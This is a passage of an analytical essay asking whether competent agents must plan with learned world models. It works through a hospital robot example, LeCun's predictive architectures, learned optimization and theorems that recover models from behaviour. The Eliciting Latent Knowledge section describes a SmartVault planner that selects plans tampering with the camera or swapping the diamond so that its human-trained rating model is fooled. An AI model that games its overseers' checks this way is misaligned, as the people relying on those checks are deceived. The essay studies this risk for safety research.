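# Does competent action require planning with a learned predictive model?

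## What the question asks: predictors, planners and policies

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the results of several candidates. A chess program does this when it examines thousands of continuations before each move. Other systems go straight from a situation to an action without predicting what will follow, much as a practised typist presses keys. Engineers build both kinds and many mixtures of the two. Systems that act directly can clearly handle easy tasks. People disagree about whether any system could do hard tasks well without predicting consequences, and whether a system that learns to do them well through training ends up with a predictor inside, even though nobody put one there.

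This question contains several questions. Telling them apart requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) learns from a numerical score for what it does. One small example can illustrate all of these terms.

### Two corridors and a door

A delivery robot carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. Corridor A takes 4 minutes and corridor B takes 6. Today, a door halfway along A has a lock that opens 5 minutes after anything reaches it, so the trip through A now takes 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 minutes. The trip through B still takes 6.

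The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's position and whether the lock is on. A description that omits the lock is not a full state, because two mornings that fit it can unfold differently. An action is a choice open to the robot, such as entering A, entering B, waiting or turning round. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. With the lock on, a robot that drives at the door stays where it is with probability 1. If the lock is on one day in ten and no notice goes out, the right forecast for a robot trying to enter A is 0.9 for an open door and 0.1 for a shut one.

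A goal is a condition to bring about, here medicine on the ward. A reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. A reward of −1 per minute favours quick trips, since a 4-minute trip scores −4. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the standard formalism, a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition function, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. Discounting matters little for a ten-minute trip, so γ can be set to 1.

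A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. The rule uses the history because the robot cannot see the door from the pharmacy, and a 9-minute trip yesterday is evidence about today. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent computes the rule, so a two-line table, a neural network and a program that searches for an hour before outputting "B" are all policies. A planner is therefore one way of computing a policy. The contrast between planners and other policies concerns what happens between input and output, so it can be very hard to settle from outside.

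A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state, or from an action in a state. After enough ordinary days, the robot's estimates at the pharmacy settle at −4 for A and −6 for B, so it takes A. Model-free learning means training a policy or value function from experience, without training a separate predictor. A common rule moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new result. With α = 0.1 and the door locked every day, the estimate for A falls from −4 to −4.5, −4.95, −5.36, −5.72 and −6.05, so the robot makes five slow trips and switches to B on the sixth. It has adapted using only two numbers, without representing the door. When the door is unlocked, the robot will keep taking B unless it sometimes tries A again to check.

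Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible agent on the same task. On the first locked day the best possible trip takes 6 minutes.

| Robot | What it does | Minutes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a notice about the lock | Predicts 9 for A and 6 for B, takes B | 6 | 0 |
| Trained habit | Takes A, waits at the door | 9 | 3 |
| Planner without a notice | Predicts 4 for A, takes A, waits at the door | 9 | 3 |
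| Robot that turns back at any shut door | Goes 2 minutes in, 2 back, then 6 through B | 10 | 4 |

The planner that gets no notice of the lock does no better than the robot that acts from habit. It uses its predictor and its search correctly, but the predictor represents the door as open. When it reaches the lock, it can plan again. Waiting would take 5 + 2 = 7 minutes and going back would take 2 + 6 = 8, so it waits. Of the three robots that enter A, only the one that turns back visibly responds to the lock, and it takes the longest.

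Regret also depends on which agent counts as the best possible one. If no notice ever goes out, the fair comparison is with the best robot that has the same information. Suppose the lock is on at random for a fraction p of days. Always taking A then averages 4 + 5p minutes, which is faster than B as long as p is below 0.4. If the lock is on one day in ten, always taking A averages 4.5 minutes, and planning would not improve on that.

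### What a predictor is, and what planning adds

A predictor, or world model, is a learned function that takes a situation and an action and predicts what will happen next. Researchers use "world model" much more loosely. Zhu lists dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and defines the term broadly to include any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. That definition is reasonable for an introduction to the field but too broad for asking whether competence requires prediction. Under it, a robot that has recorded "the door is locked" has a world model, even though the record only describes the present, so the answer would trivially be yes.

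A planner's model must also take the action as an input. Zhu separates models of the form p(o′ | h, a), which predict the next observation o′ from the history and a chosen action, from models of the form p(o′ | h), which leave the action out and so average over whatever behaviour was in their data. A model of the second kind, trained on a year of footage from the robot's camera, will correctly predict that corridor A comes into view next, because the robot always goes that way. It can't predict what would happen if the robot went into corridor B instead, because it has no input for that choice.

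Planning adds the step of comparing 9 with 6 and choosing B. In explicit planning, a search procedure written by the designers calls a simulator or learned predictor. The usual example is DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which learns a predictor and then runs a tree search over it to pick each move. Internal planning happens inside a trained network that was not given a search procedure, and it is much harder to identify. Chung and colleagues sort agents into explicitly planning, implicitly planning and non-planning ones. Their implicit planners have no world model and no planning algorithm, yet show planning-like behaviour, such as doing better with more computation. Behaviour is an unreliable test, though, because a robot carrying a card that reads "lock off: A; lock on: B" also behaves as if it had thought ahead.

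Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, make the same complaint about behavioural evidence. They require an agent to form plans internally, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Under their definition, the agent can make these predictions in any way, so it doesn't need a separate world model. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) distinguishes plans from search. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. A robot with a memorised route (through A, up the lift, left at the desk) has a plan in this sense but hasn't done any search. Finding a plan inside a network is therefore weaker evidence than finding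 a comparison between plans. The comparison can be rough, though, because the definition of search allows heuristics and partial models. A network that represented only that a locked door is worse than the detour could still rank B above A.

### Planning on the spot and planning beforehand

A system can use a predictor when it acts or only during training. These uses are usually called decision-time planning and background planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes them by whether the agent uses the model to choose its behaviour while interacting with the environment or to improve itself between interactions. A decision-time planner typically executes only the first step of its best plan, then plans again with new observations. In background planning, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, the system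 generates imaginary trajectories with its model and uses them as extra experience for model-free training.

Suppose a computer in the hospital basement runs a predictor overnight on both corridors. It predicts 4 minutes for A and 6 for B with the lock off, and 9 for A and 6 for B with the lock on, then reduces these results to the two-line card. In the morning the robot receives the lock notice, looks up the card, takes B and arrives in 6 minutes, without predicting anything itself.

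This is amortisation, which means training a network (or here, printing a card) to output directly the answers that a search would have found. Zhu uses the word this way for policies that learn inside a predictive model. A post from Conjecture, an AI safety company, uses it more broadly. It contrasts direct optimisers, which select actions by assessing the utility of specific trajectories, with amortised ones, which learn a mapping from inputs to solutions, and it counts all model-free reinforcement learning as amortised. By that standard the trained habit is amortised even though no search ever ran. The narrower usage is more helpful here because part of the dispute is whether a predictor helped produce the policy.

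The two arrangements differ in flexibility and speed. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that decision-time planning lets designers train a model on data without rewards and then optimise any reward function with it, but makes acting much slower. Suppose ward staff ask for quiet, so that a minute in B now counts double. An on-board planner with the lock notice compares 9 for A with 12 for B and takes A. The card takes no time to consult, but it still has "lock on: B" printed on it until somebody reruns the basement job.

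### Four claims that people run together

With the terms in place, "you need a world model to be competent" turns out to cover at least four separate claims.

- Competence at hard tasks needs an explicit planner.
- A competent policy must encode a predictive model. This means that someone could recover from the policy information about how the environment works, whether or not the policy uses that information to plan.
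- A competent policy plans internally.
- Learning a predictor is the cheapest route to competence.

The card shows that an explicit planner isn't necessary, at least in this hospital, since the robot that carries it has zero regret. The basement computer was arguably an explicit planner, but the robot could get the same card without it by trying both corridors with the lock off and on, with the notice as an input. This would take four trips and 25 minutes.

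A policy can also encode a model without planning. If the notice gives the delay in corridor A as d minutes, a robot with zero regret takes A when 4 + d is less than 6, so its choice must switch at d = 2. Someone who watches it respond to enough different notices can find that threshold and work out from its behaviour alone that B takes 2 minutes longer than A. They can't work out how long either corridor takes, because corridors of 14 and 16 minutes would produce the same choices. The robot can make all these choices without planning, just by checking whether d exceeds 2.

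A different network, trained on the same job, might compute 2 + d + 2, compare it with 6 and take the smaller. It would be planning internally, without an explicit planner, yet it would behave exactly like the threshold robot on every possible notice. So competence at this task doesn't require internal planning, even if the network somebody happens to train does plan. A good deal of the confusion in the debate comes from treating "some competent policies do this" as if it meant "every competent policy must".

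A system could need an explicit planner even if the network inside it never plans. For example, a robot might work in a huge hospital where the locks change every morning, with a network too small to store a route for every arrangement of locks and too shallow to search for one itself. The designers would then have to add a search procedure outside the network, and the whole system would be competent even though the network still did not plan.

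How much learning each approach requires is a separate question. If the building has ten doors that lock independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of locks. A learner that treats each pattern as a separate case has to meet them all. A predictor needs only the corridor times and ten delays, which it can add up even for patterns that have never occurred. The predictor therefore requires less learning, though a card with 1,024 lines would work just as well once learned. (A network that generalises from one pattern to another would need fewer than 1,024 examples, but finding out how many fewer would take experiments.) With one door that never locks, two timed trips establish that A is faster. Learning to predict everything the robot would see on the way, including trolleys and visitors, would take far more learning and wouldn't change the choice. The fact that A is faster can still be inferred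 from the resulting policy, so the policy encodes a small part of a model even where learning a full predictor is wasteful.

Planning with a learned predictive model could be the easiest way to achieve competent action without being required for it. Ease may still matter more than necessity in practice, since developers mostly build whatever gets them to a working system soonest.

### Competent at what?

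None of the four claims has a truth value until somebody fixes what "competent" means, and writers on the subject often leave it open.

Competence can mean doing one fixed task well. If the pharmacy and the ward stay the same and the door never locks, the simple rule "always take A" has zero regret and involves no prediction. The claim that competence requires prediction must therefore be about a more demanding kind of competence. Some fixed tasks, such as chess, are still hard.

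Competence can mean reaching many different goals in the same surroundings. Suppose requests come with deadlines, and the robot should decline any job it cannot finish in time so that a porter can take it. On days without a lock, it has to accept jobs with deadlines of 4 minutes or more, or 6 minutes or more if the job must go through B. An observer can work out both corridor times from these thresholds, but could not from the robot's choice of the fastest route. The more goals a policy covers, the more its behaviour reveals about the environment. This is the intuition behind a proof, mentioned in a footnote in *Reinforcement Learning*, that an agent able to learn a policy for any multi-step goal must implicitly be learning a world model.

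Competence can also mean coping when the environment changes. It then depends heavily on which changes occurred in training and which ones the agent is told about. The card handles the lock because the lock was present when the robot learned. Suppose a wet floor adds 4 minutes to B on a day when the lock is also on, so that A takes 9 minutes and B takes 10. The card still sends the robot down B, for a regret of 1 minute. A planner that can add the new delay to its predictor takes A, but one whose predictor cannot represent wet floors also takes B. Planning helps with new combinations of conditions only if the predictor covers those conditions.

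Zhu writes the general objective as a single policy's expected total reward over a distribution of environments and tasks. Poor performance in rare cases may lower this average only slightly. With the lock on one day in ten, the robot that follows its habit takes an average of 0.3 minutes longer per trip than a planner that gets the notices, and few people would call that incompetent. But if the medicine spoils after 7 minutes, the same robot ruins every delivery it makes on a locked day.

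## The argument that powerful systems will plan with a learned predictor

The hospital robot had two corridors to compare, and anyone could check its arithmetic. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the AI safety group Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical planner whose options are too complicated for its owner to follow. The paper is mainly about how to get honest answers out of such a system, but it also explains what a powerful planner with a learned predictor might look like and why somebody might build one.

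### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and many sensors and actuators, but the owner doesn't know how to combine them to stop a clever robbery, so an AI system runs the actuators. The core of the system is a learned predictor, which takes the stream of images from the camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions.

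People can't follow most of these action sequences, but they can watch a predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. The designers train a second model to imitate those judgments. The system then searches for the action sequence whose predicted video gets the highest rating. This is the sequence a that maximises R(P(o, a)), where P is the predictor, R is the rating model and o is the camera record so far.

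For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force search. A real vault couldn't use one, because even twenty actuators that are each on or off at ten successive moments allow 2²⁰⁰ action sequences, about 10⁶⁰. They add in a footnote that a more interesting system might learn a policy or a value function, or run a tree search with learned heuristics.

The best-rated plan might remove the diamond and still produce a video that looks fine, because the rating model is given only the video. The plan could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor, however, seems to need information that the video doesn't show. Suppose a thief puts a small screen showing the diamond in front of the lens, and a minute later the lights in the vault fail. A real diamond would disappear into the dark, while the screen would keep glowing. To predict both videos correctly,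 the predictor must somehow distinguish the real diamond from the screen before the lights fail.

Christiano and colleagues make this inference in general terms, arguing that a model that didn't in some sense "know" about the tampering couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. The inference is good for a very accurate predictor, but if tampering appears in one training video in a million, a predictor can ignore it and still have an excellent average score. Christiano and colleagues themselves expect realistic predictors to be messy, with some heuristics and correlations mixed in. How much a predictor represents about hidden facts depends on its accuracy in the cases where those facts change what the camera shows.

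### What the SmartVault's authors claim

Christiano and colleagues consider avoiding the problem by not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted consequences. They worry, however, that choosing plans this way may prove "a very effective strategy" for powerful systems. If it does, they say, there may be strong incentives to build such systems, and someone may deploy them despite everyone's best efforts and significant risks.

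The worry in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is conditional on planning with a learned predictor turning out to be very effective. The report gives no probability for that and doesn't claim that competence requires such planning. It is looking for safety methods that work in the worst case, so the possibility only has to be plausible. Citing its SmartVault example as evidence that capable systems must plan misreads the report.

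An appendix makes a stronger-sounding claim, but only about agents that plan. It sketches a way of guiding an AI system by asking it conditional questions, such as how a person would answer some question next week if the system took one action now and another later. The appendix expresses doubt about whether that is a reasonable thing to ask of a model, and presents it as plausible only because any agent that plans over long horizons must "at least implicitly consider these kinds of counterfactuals anyway". The robot with the two-line card delivers its medicine without considering any counterfactuals, which is consistent with this claim because the robot doesn't plan.

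### LeCun's case for predictors

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a more positive case, starting from how quickly people learn. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, whereas self-driving systems fell well short of human reliability even after millions of simulated trials. LeCun suggests that the explanation may be world models, which people and animals build mostly by watching.

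His proposed agent can act in two ways. In "Mode-2" it plans:

1. A perception module estimates the current state s[0], and an actor module proposes actions a[0], …, a[T].
2. The world model predicts each next state in turn, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
3. A cost module scores each predicted state, and the scores add up to a total, F = ΣC(s[t]).
4. The actor revises its proposal to lower F, and repeats this until the cost is low.
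5. The agent carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the result and starts again.

In "Mode-1", a policy module maps the state straight to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), in one pass. LeCun calls planning in Mode-2 "onerous" because it runs the world model repeatedly and ties up the agent's only copy. His agent therefore amortises planning by training the policy to reproduce the planner's choices, and after enough practice it can act without planning. So even LeCun, probably the most prominent advocate of predictors, expects a skilled agent to do much of what it does by reflex. His argument mainly supports the claim that a predictor is the most efficient route to competence.

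He also wants the predictor to skip irrelevant detail. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers, and the predictor predicts the list for the next observation instead of the observation itself.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a company based on this view. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion. He now criticizes large language models, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him as saying that they are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. In October 2026, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (The Korea Times, 2026), he granted that they do very well at coding and mathematics, which he considers predictable, but said that they don't reliably predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. As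 evidence, he pointed to the lack of fully self-driving cars and of robots that can do what a ten-year-old can.

The gap he points to is weaker evidence for his view than he suggests, because we would see much the same gap if the solution were better hands, more data from robots, or larger policies trained the ordinary way. And if coding and mathematics don't need his kind of world model, he is claiming that physical competence needs one, which is narrower than claiming that all competence does.

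### Five premises

Neither LeCun nor the SmartVault's authors set out a complete argument that powerful systems will be planners, but one can be put together from their materials:

1. Hard tasks produce situations so new that no stored response fits them.
2. There is plenty of data for training a predictor.
3. One predictor serves many goals.
4. Search turns a predictor and a goal into good actions.
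5. Competition rewards whoever deploys the result.

If all five premises hold, somebody will probably build powerful planners. It doesn't follow that competence requires planning, because that conclusion needs the further premise that nothing else works as well.

The phrase "stored response" weakens the premise about novelty, because trained networks aren't lookup tables, which fail on any situation they don't contain. The robot that checks whether a lock delay exceeds 2 minutes will respond correctly to a delay of 3.7 minutes that it has never met, without predicting anything. LeCun argues that an agent with an objective copes better with unexpected conditions than one with preordained behaviour, but he is comparing it with behaviour that engineers programmed by hand. The premise holds only where no reasonably small rule captures how the right action depends on the situation. Complexity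 theory can establish whether such tasks exist, but finding out how often they come up requires experiments that give trained networks unfamiliar problems, with and without planning.

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reproduces LeCun's favourite calculation comparing text with visual data. Nearly all public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, for a total of about 115 terabytes. So visual data is abundant, though much of it is repetitive. A bigger problem is that most recorded video comes without a record of the actions somebody chose, which a planner's predictor needs as an input.

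Training the predictor on video first is a partial fix. *VJEPA* (2026) describes earlier work in which a JEPA learned from internet video and then had a lighter round of training with actions. Robots could then handle objects by planning, without training on the specific task. But *LeWorldModel* (2026), which trains a compact JEPA directly from pixels, still depends on action labels and on recorded data with sufficient coverage. The need for such data looks like a serious obstacle for the SmartVault, because its predictor has to be right about very sophisticated plans, and footage of such plans doesn't exist until something carries them out. Christiano and colleagues suggest that designers may have to train the predictor in rounds, on increasingly sophisticated plans. The relevant evidence would be measurements of how well predictors do on actions unlike those in their training data.

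The hospital's request for quiet supports the third premise, that one predictor can serve many goals, since the planner only had to count corridor B double. But the premise assumes that the predictor keeps track of whatever the new goal depends on. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) states as a formal proposition that predictive sufficiency does not imply control sufficiency, meaning that a compressed state can be good enough for prediction but not for choosing actions. In an extreme case, if a JEPA's encoder maps every image to the same list of numbers, the predictor can forecast the next list perfectly but is useless for choosing actions. *LeWorldModel* prevents this collapse by pushing the lists towards a spread-out, bell-shaped distribution. Experiments that change the goal after training test the premise directly. The theorems that recover a model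 from an agent's behaviour work in the other direction, starting from an agent that can reach many goals and deriving what it must have encoded.

### Searching against a bad predictor

The fourth premise is that search turns prediction into good action. The predictor may be too inaccurate for this to work, which I think is the most important objection in practice.

Errors accumulate over a long plan. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, and one wrong step makes the rest wrong, a 100-step prediction is right about 37% of the time.

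Search makes this worse, because it favours plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose one good plan is worth 5 and the others are worth nothing, but the predictor has a 1% chance of scoring each worthless plan at 10. With 10 worthless plans, there is about a 10% chance that one of them scores highest. With 1,000 it is practically certain, so a more thorough search gives a worse choice. The SmartVault has a related problem even with a perfect predictor, because search also favours plans that the rating model overrates.

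The usual reply is to plan a short way ahead, act, observe the result and replan. That helps when mistakes show up early and can be undone. Otherwise designers need better predictors, or planning at several levels of detail so that a long task takes fewer predicted steps. *LeWorldModel* reports that its planning is still restricted to short horizons, and Tech Times describes preprints from LeCun's circle as showing that current models stay brittle. These are small research systems, so they are weak evidence about what powerful ones will manage, but they do show that combining a decent predictor with a search procedure doesn't guarantee a competent agent. Experiments that vary the predictor's accuracy and the amount of search would show where extra search starts to worsen performance.

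### What competition rewards

The SmartVault worry depends heavily on the premise about competition, because the dangerous system will exist even if most developers hold back and only one deploys it.

But competition favors whatever gives the best results for the money, and that may not be a planner. A planner uses compute to search every time it acts. A company could use a planner in development, train a policy on its choices and sell only the policy. Buyers might also prefer designs that drop the predictor or leave the final choice to people, if these perform nearly as well. Investment doesn't settle the matter either. AMI Labs has its billion dollars, but Dina describes LeCun's move as a bet against the industry, so many developers under competitive pressure have evidently chosen other approaches. The relevant evidence for this premise is how working systems have performed and what they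 cost to run.

### Search that training might find by itself

The SmartVault's designers write its search procedure. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask whether training could produce a search procedure inside a network that nobody designed to search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best would be an optimizer. A bottle cap isn't, because it keeps water in without searching for anything. Their argument therefore supports the claim about internal planning, although their definition also covers searches that involve very little prediction.

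They give two reasons why training might favour such networks. One is that search generalises. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits of "optimization power", where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. It takes f(x) of those bits to produce a network that can do x bits of searching when it runs, and the rest goes into tuning, spread over all N instances. Each instance then gets

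(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Hubinger and colleagues leave f open, but numbers help. Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 50x. A network that never searches gets 1,000/N bits per instance, while one that puts everything into search gets 20. With 10 instances, tuning wins by 100 to 20. With 100 instances, search wins by 20 to 10.

The result depends heavily on the instances having nothing in common. If what the network learns from one instance also works on nine others, the 100 instances are equivalent to 10, and tuning again does better. The paper describes this as a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

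Their other reason is that a general method can be more compact than a memorised solution. A network can solve a long maze by storing every turn or by storing a general method for finding paths. If every junction offers left or right, the stored route takes one bit per junction. A general method that takes 2,000 bits would then be longer than the stored route for a path with 500 junctions, but shorter for one with 5,000. Training that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver even if the network trains on only one maze.

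Hubinger and colleagues also make much of the case against their own argument. Search takes time, so pressure for fast answers favours tuned heuristics. Training usually improves a network by small steps, so it might never reach a search algorithm if a partial one is useless. If developers build in a search procedure by hand, the network benefits less from learning another. They thought heuristics were generally the better choice for many models of the time, whose developers spent far more computation on training than on running them.

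This raises the objection that heuristics may be good enough. Simple rules play perfect tic-tac-toe. For chess, Go and shogi, the authors reply that the best programs of 2019 used hand-written tree search, and that a plain value network good at chess would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally, given reasonable limits on computation. This guess is testable, and inspecting trained networks provides evidence about it. Competence also doesn't require being the best. A chess program can lose to the champion program and still beat every human, and a delivery robot that is already on time gains nothing from searching harder. Good-enough heuristics are much less attractive where a small advantage wins the whole contest, as in trading or war.

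### Hybrids

Many systems don't fit either side of the argument. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a single model that can act directly as a policy or plan by proposing actions and evaluating them with its own learned predictions. *LePlanner* (2026) presents an amortised controller for world models, for tasks such as passing through a doorway and pushing objects. If policies and planners blend like this, a forecast that powerful systems "will plan" could be correct but uninformative.

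Christiano and colleagues don't think hybrids change their basic picture, and for their purposes that seems right. If a policy suggests 16 plans and the system picks the one whose predicted outcome is rated best, it can still pick one that makes the camera show a false image. But the hybrid's competence may owe very little to planning. If the policy is already right 98% of the time, even perfect selection among its suggestions can add at most 2 percentage points. Selection can add much more when the policy is weak, since 16 suggestions with an independent 30% chance each of being good would give a success rate of over 99%.

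## Theorems that recover a model from an agent's behaviour

A handful of theorems assume that an agent already performs well and derive what an observer could learn about its environment from its choices, whereas the arguments for planning start from what hard tasks seem to need. The hospital robot was a small example, because its choices revealed that corridor B takes 2 minutes longer than corridor A. These theorems bear on the claim that a competent policy must encode a predictive model. How much of a model they recover depends mainly on how many goals the agent can reach.

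### Agents with one goal

The oldest of these results is in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970), by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. They consider a regulator that sees the state of a system and responds to keep some outcome as steady as possible. They measure steadiness by entropy, which is zero when the outcome never varies and grows as the outcome spreads over more values. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy always responds to the same state in the same way. If it sometimes responded to one state in two ways with different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. If both responses had the same outcome, it could drop one of them and be simpler.

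The theorem establishes that the best simple regulator is a fixed rule from states to responses, and Conant and Ashby call that rule a model of the system. This is a very generous use of the word. Suppose the outcome is the delivery time and the state is whether the door in corridor A is locked. A robot that always takes corridor B arrives after 6 minutes every day, so the entropy is zero and no regulator can beat it. The robot satisfies the theorem while ignoring the lock. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *General agents contain world models*, that the supposed model could be a constant function. Zero entropy doesn't imply success either, since a robot that dawdled so as to take exactly 9 minutes every day would score just as well.

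John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a repair in a 2021 post called *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. His regulator compresses evidence about the system into a note before it learns which of many games it will play, and then acts using only the note and the game. Suppose the maintenance log makes a lock either 10% or 30% likely, so that corridor A takes 4.5 or 5.5 minutes on average. The time for corridor B varies, and the robot learns it only after writing the note. The note has to distinguish the two cases because, when B takes 5 minutes, the robot should choose A in the first case and B in the second. If the set of games is rich enough, the shortest adequate note is equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the evidence.

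That is much closer to a model, and it arises because the regulator does not know its goal in advance. But a belief that the door is probably locked describes the present without predicting what happens next.

In *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976), Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham prove a result about what a controller must contain, rather than what can be inferred from its behaviour. They study linear systems in which a controller holds some quantity at a target despite disturbances. The error must vanish in the long run, even if the system's parameters change slightly. They show that any controller meeting this requirement must use feedback from the quantity it regulates and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances and targets.

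For a constant disturbance, this copy is a running total of past errors. Suppose a robot is meant to climb a ramp at speed 1, and its speed v settles where the motor's drive equals v + 0.5. A controller that sets the drive to 1 + 9(1 − v) will settle at v = 0.95. Adding a running total of the errors removes the shortfall on any constant slope, because the total keeps growing until the error is zero. If the disturbance oscillated instead, the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same frequency. So in one sense, good control provably requires an internal model, but that model only reproduces the pattern of the disturbance. It doesn't take candidate actions as input, and the controller doesn't compare any.

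In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an agent's optimal policy for a single goal reveals about its environment. The environment has n states and m actions, and the agent sees the full state, has no memory and never randomises. Its policy therefore assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Before learning which policy is optimal, the observer treats every set of transition probabilities as equally likely.

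Learning an agent's optimal policy, which lists one of m actions for each of n states, gives an observer exactly n·log₂(m) bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state also swaps those actions in the optimal policy, so each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Environments where policies tie for best are so rare that their share is zero. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a 1/mⁿ share. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ policies, about a million, and the observer gains 20 bits.

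A full model of that environment has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 independent probabilities, and writing them down to two decimal places would take well over a thousand bits. Writing down the policy itself also takes 20 bits, so the policy can't carry more information than that about anything. The theorem therefore shows that all of the policy's information is evidence about the environment. The observer learns facts such as "in state 7, action 3 is best", which don't specify what action 3 does. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form that an internal model would take.

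The assumption of complete ignorance also matters. In real buildings, many actions are interchangeable, such as pushing a door with the left or right arm, and an observer learns nothing from an agent's choice between them.

### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind recover much more from an agent's behaviour by assuming that it can pursue many goals. They describe their result as completing a set with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and a policy, and their theorem recovers the model from a policy and its goals.

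The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes such as dropping the only vial of a medicine. The agent sees the full state and never randomises.

A simple goal specifies some desirable states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several of these sub-goals in order, and the number in the sequence is the goal's depth. Designers can also join sequences with "or". In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either carry out a fixed series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

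The regret condition compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent has to succeed at least 54% of the time. It can fail often, as long as the task is hard for everyone. The condition concerns performance only, so it applies to any architecture and any method of training.

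The theorem then states that the policy determines an estimate of every transition probability in the environment, to within a certain error, so the estimates together form a predictive model of the environment.

### Asking the agent to bet

The proof works by making the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a swing door opens on 30% of pushes and sticks on the rest, and the robot can always come back and push again. Somebody who has only the robot's policy wants to find out that 30%. They give the robot this goal:

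- either press the green button, then push the door ten times, with at most k pushes opening it;
- or press the red button, then push the door ten times, with more than k pushes opening it.

The buttons do nothing. They just make the robot commit itself with its first move. (The paper uses any two actions that the agent has available.) After that the robot has no influence over how often the door opens, so the best it can do is to press the button for the likelier alternative. The number of openings X follows a binomial distribution:

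P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(10, r) × 0.3ʳ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ʳ, summed over r from 0 to k.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Red |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Red |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Red |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Green |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Green |

As k rises, an optimal robot switches from red to green between k = 2 and k = 3. The observer concludes from this that the door opens on about 3 pushes in 10. The estimate is rough, because the robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. More attempts narrow the range.

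The regret condition prevents a mediocre robot from distorting the measurement. At k = 2, the robot can satisfy the condition by pressing green only if 0.383 is at least (1 − δ) × 0.617, which requires a δ of 0.38 or more. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch exactly where the optimal one does.

The observer looks only at the first move, so the robot doesn't need to push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function. The goals are clumsy, though, because "at most 3 openings in 10" is shorthand for 176 different sequences of openings and failures joined by "or".

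### How accurate the recovered model is

The error bound depends on the depth of the goal, which is easy to confuse with the number of attempts. Each attempt involves two sub-goals, since the robot has to get to the door and push it, and then the door has to open or stay shut. The button adds one more. So 10 attempts make a goal of depth 21, and in general N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. If P is the true transition probability and n is the depth, the error in the estimate is at most

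√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

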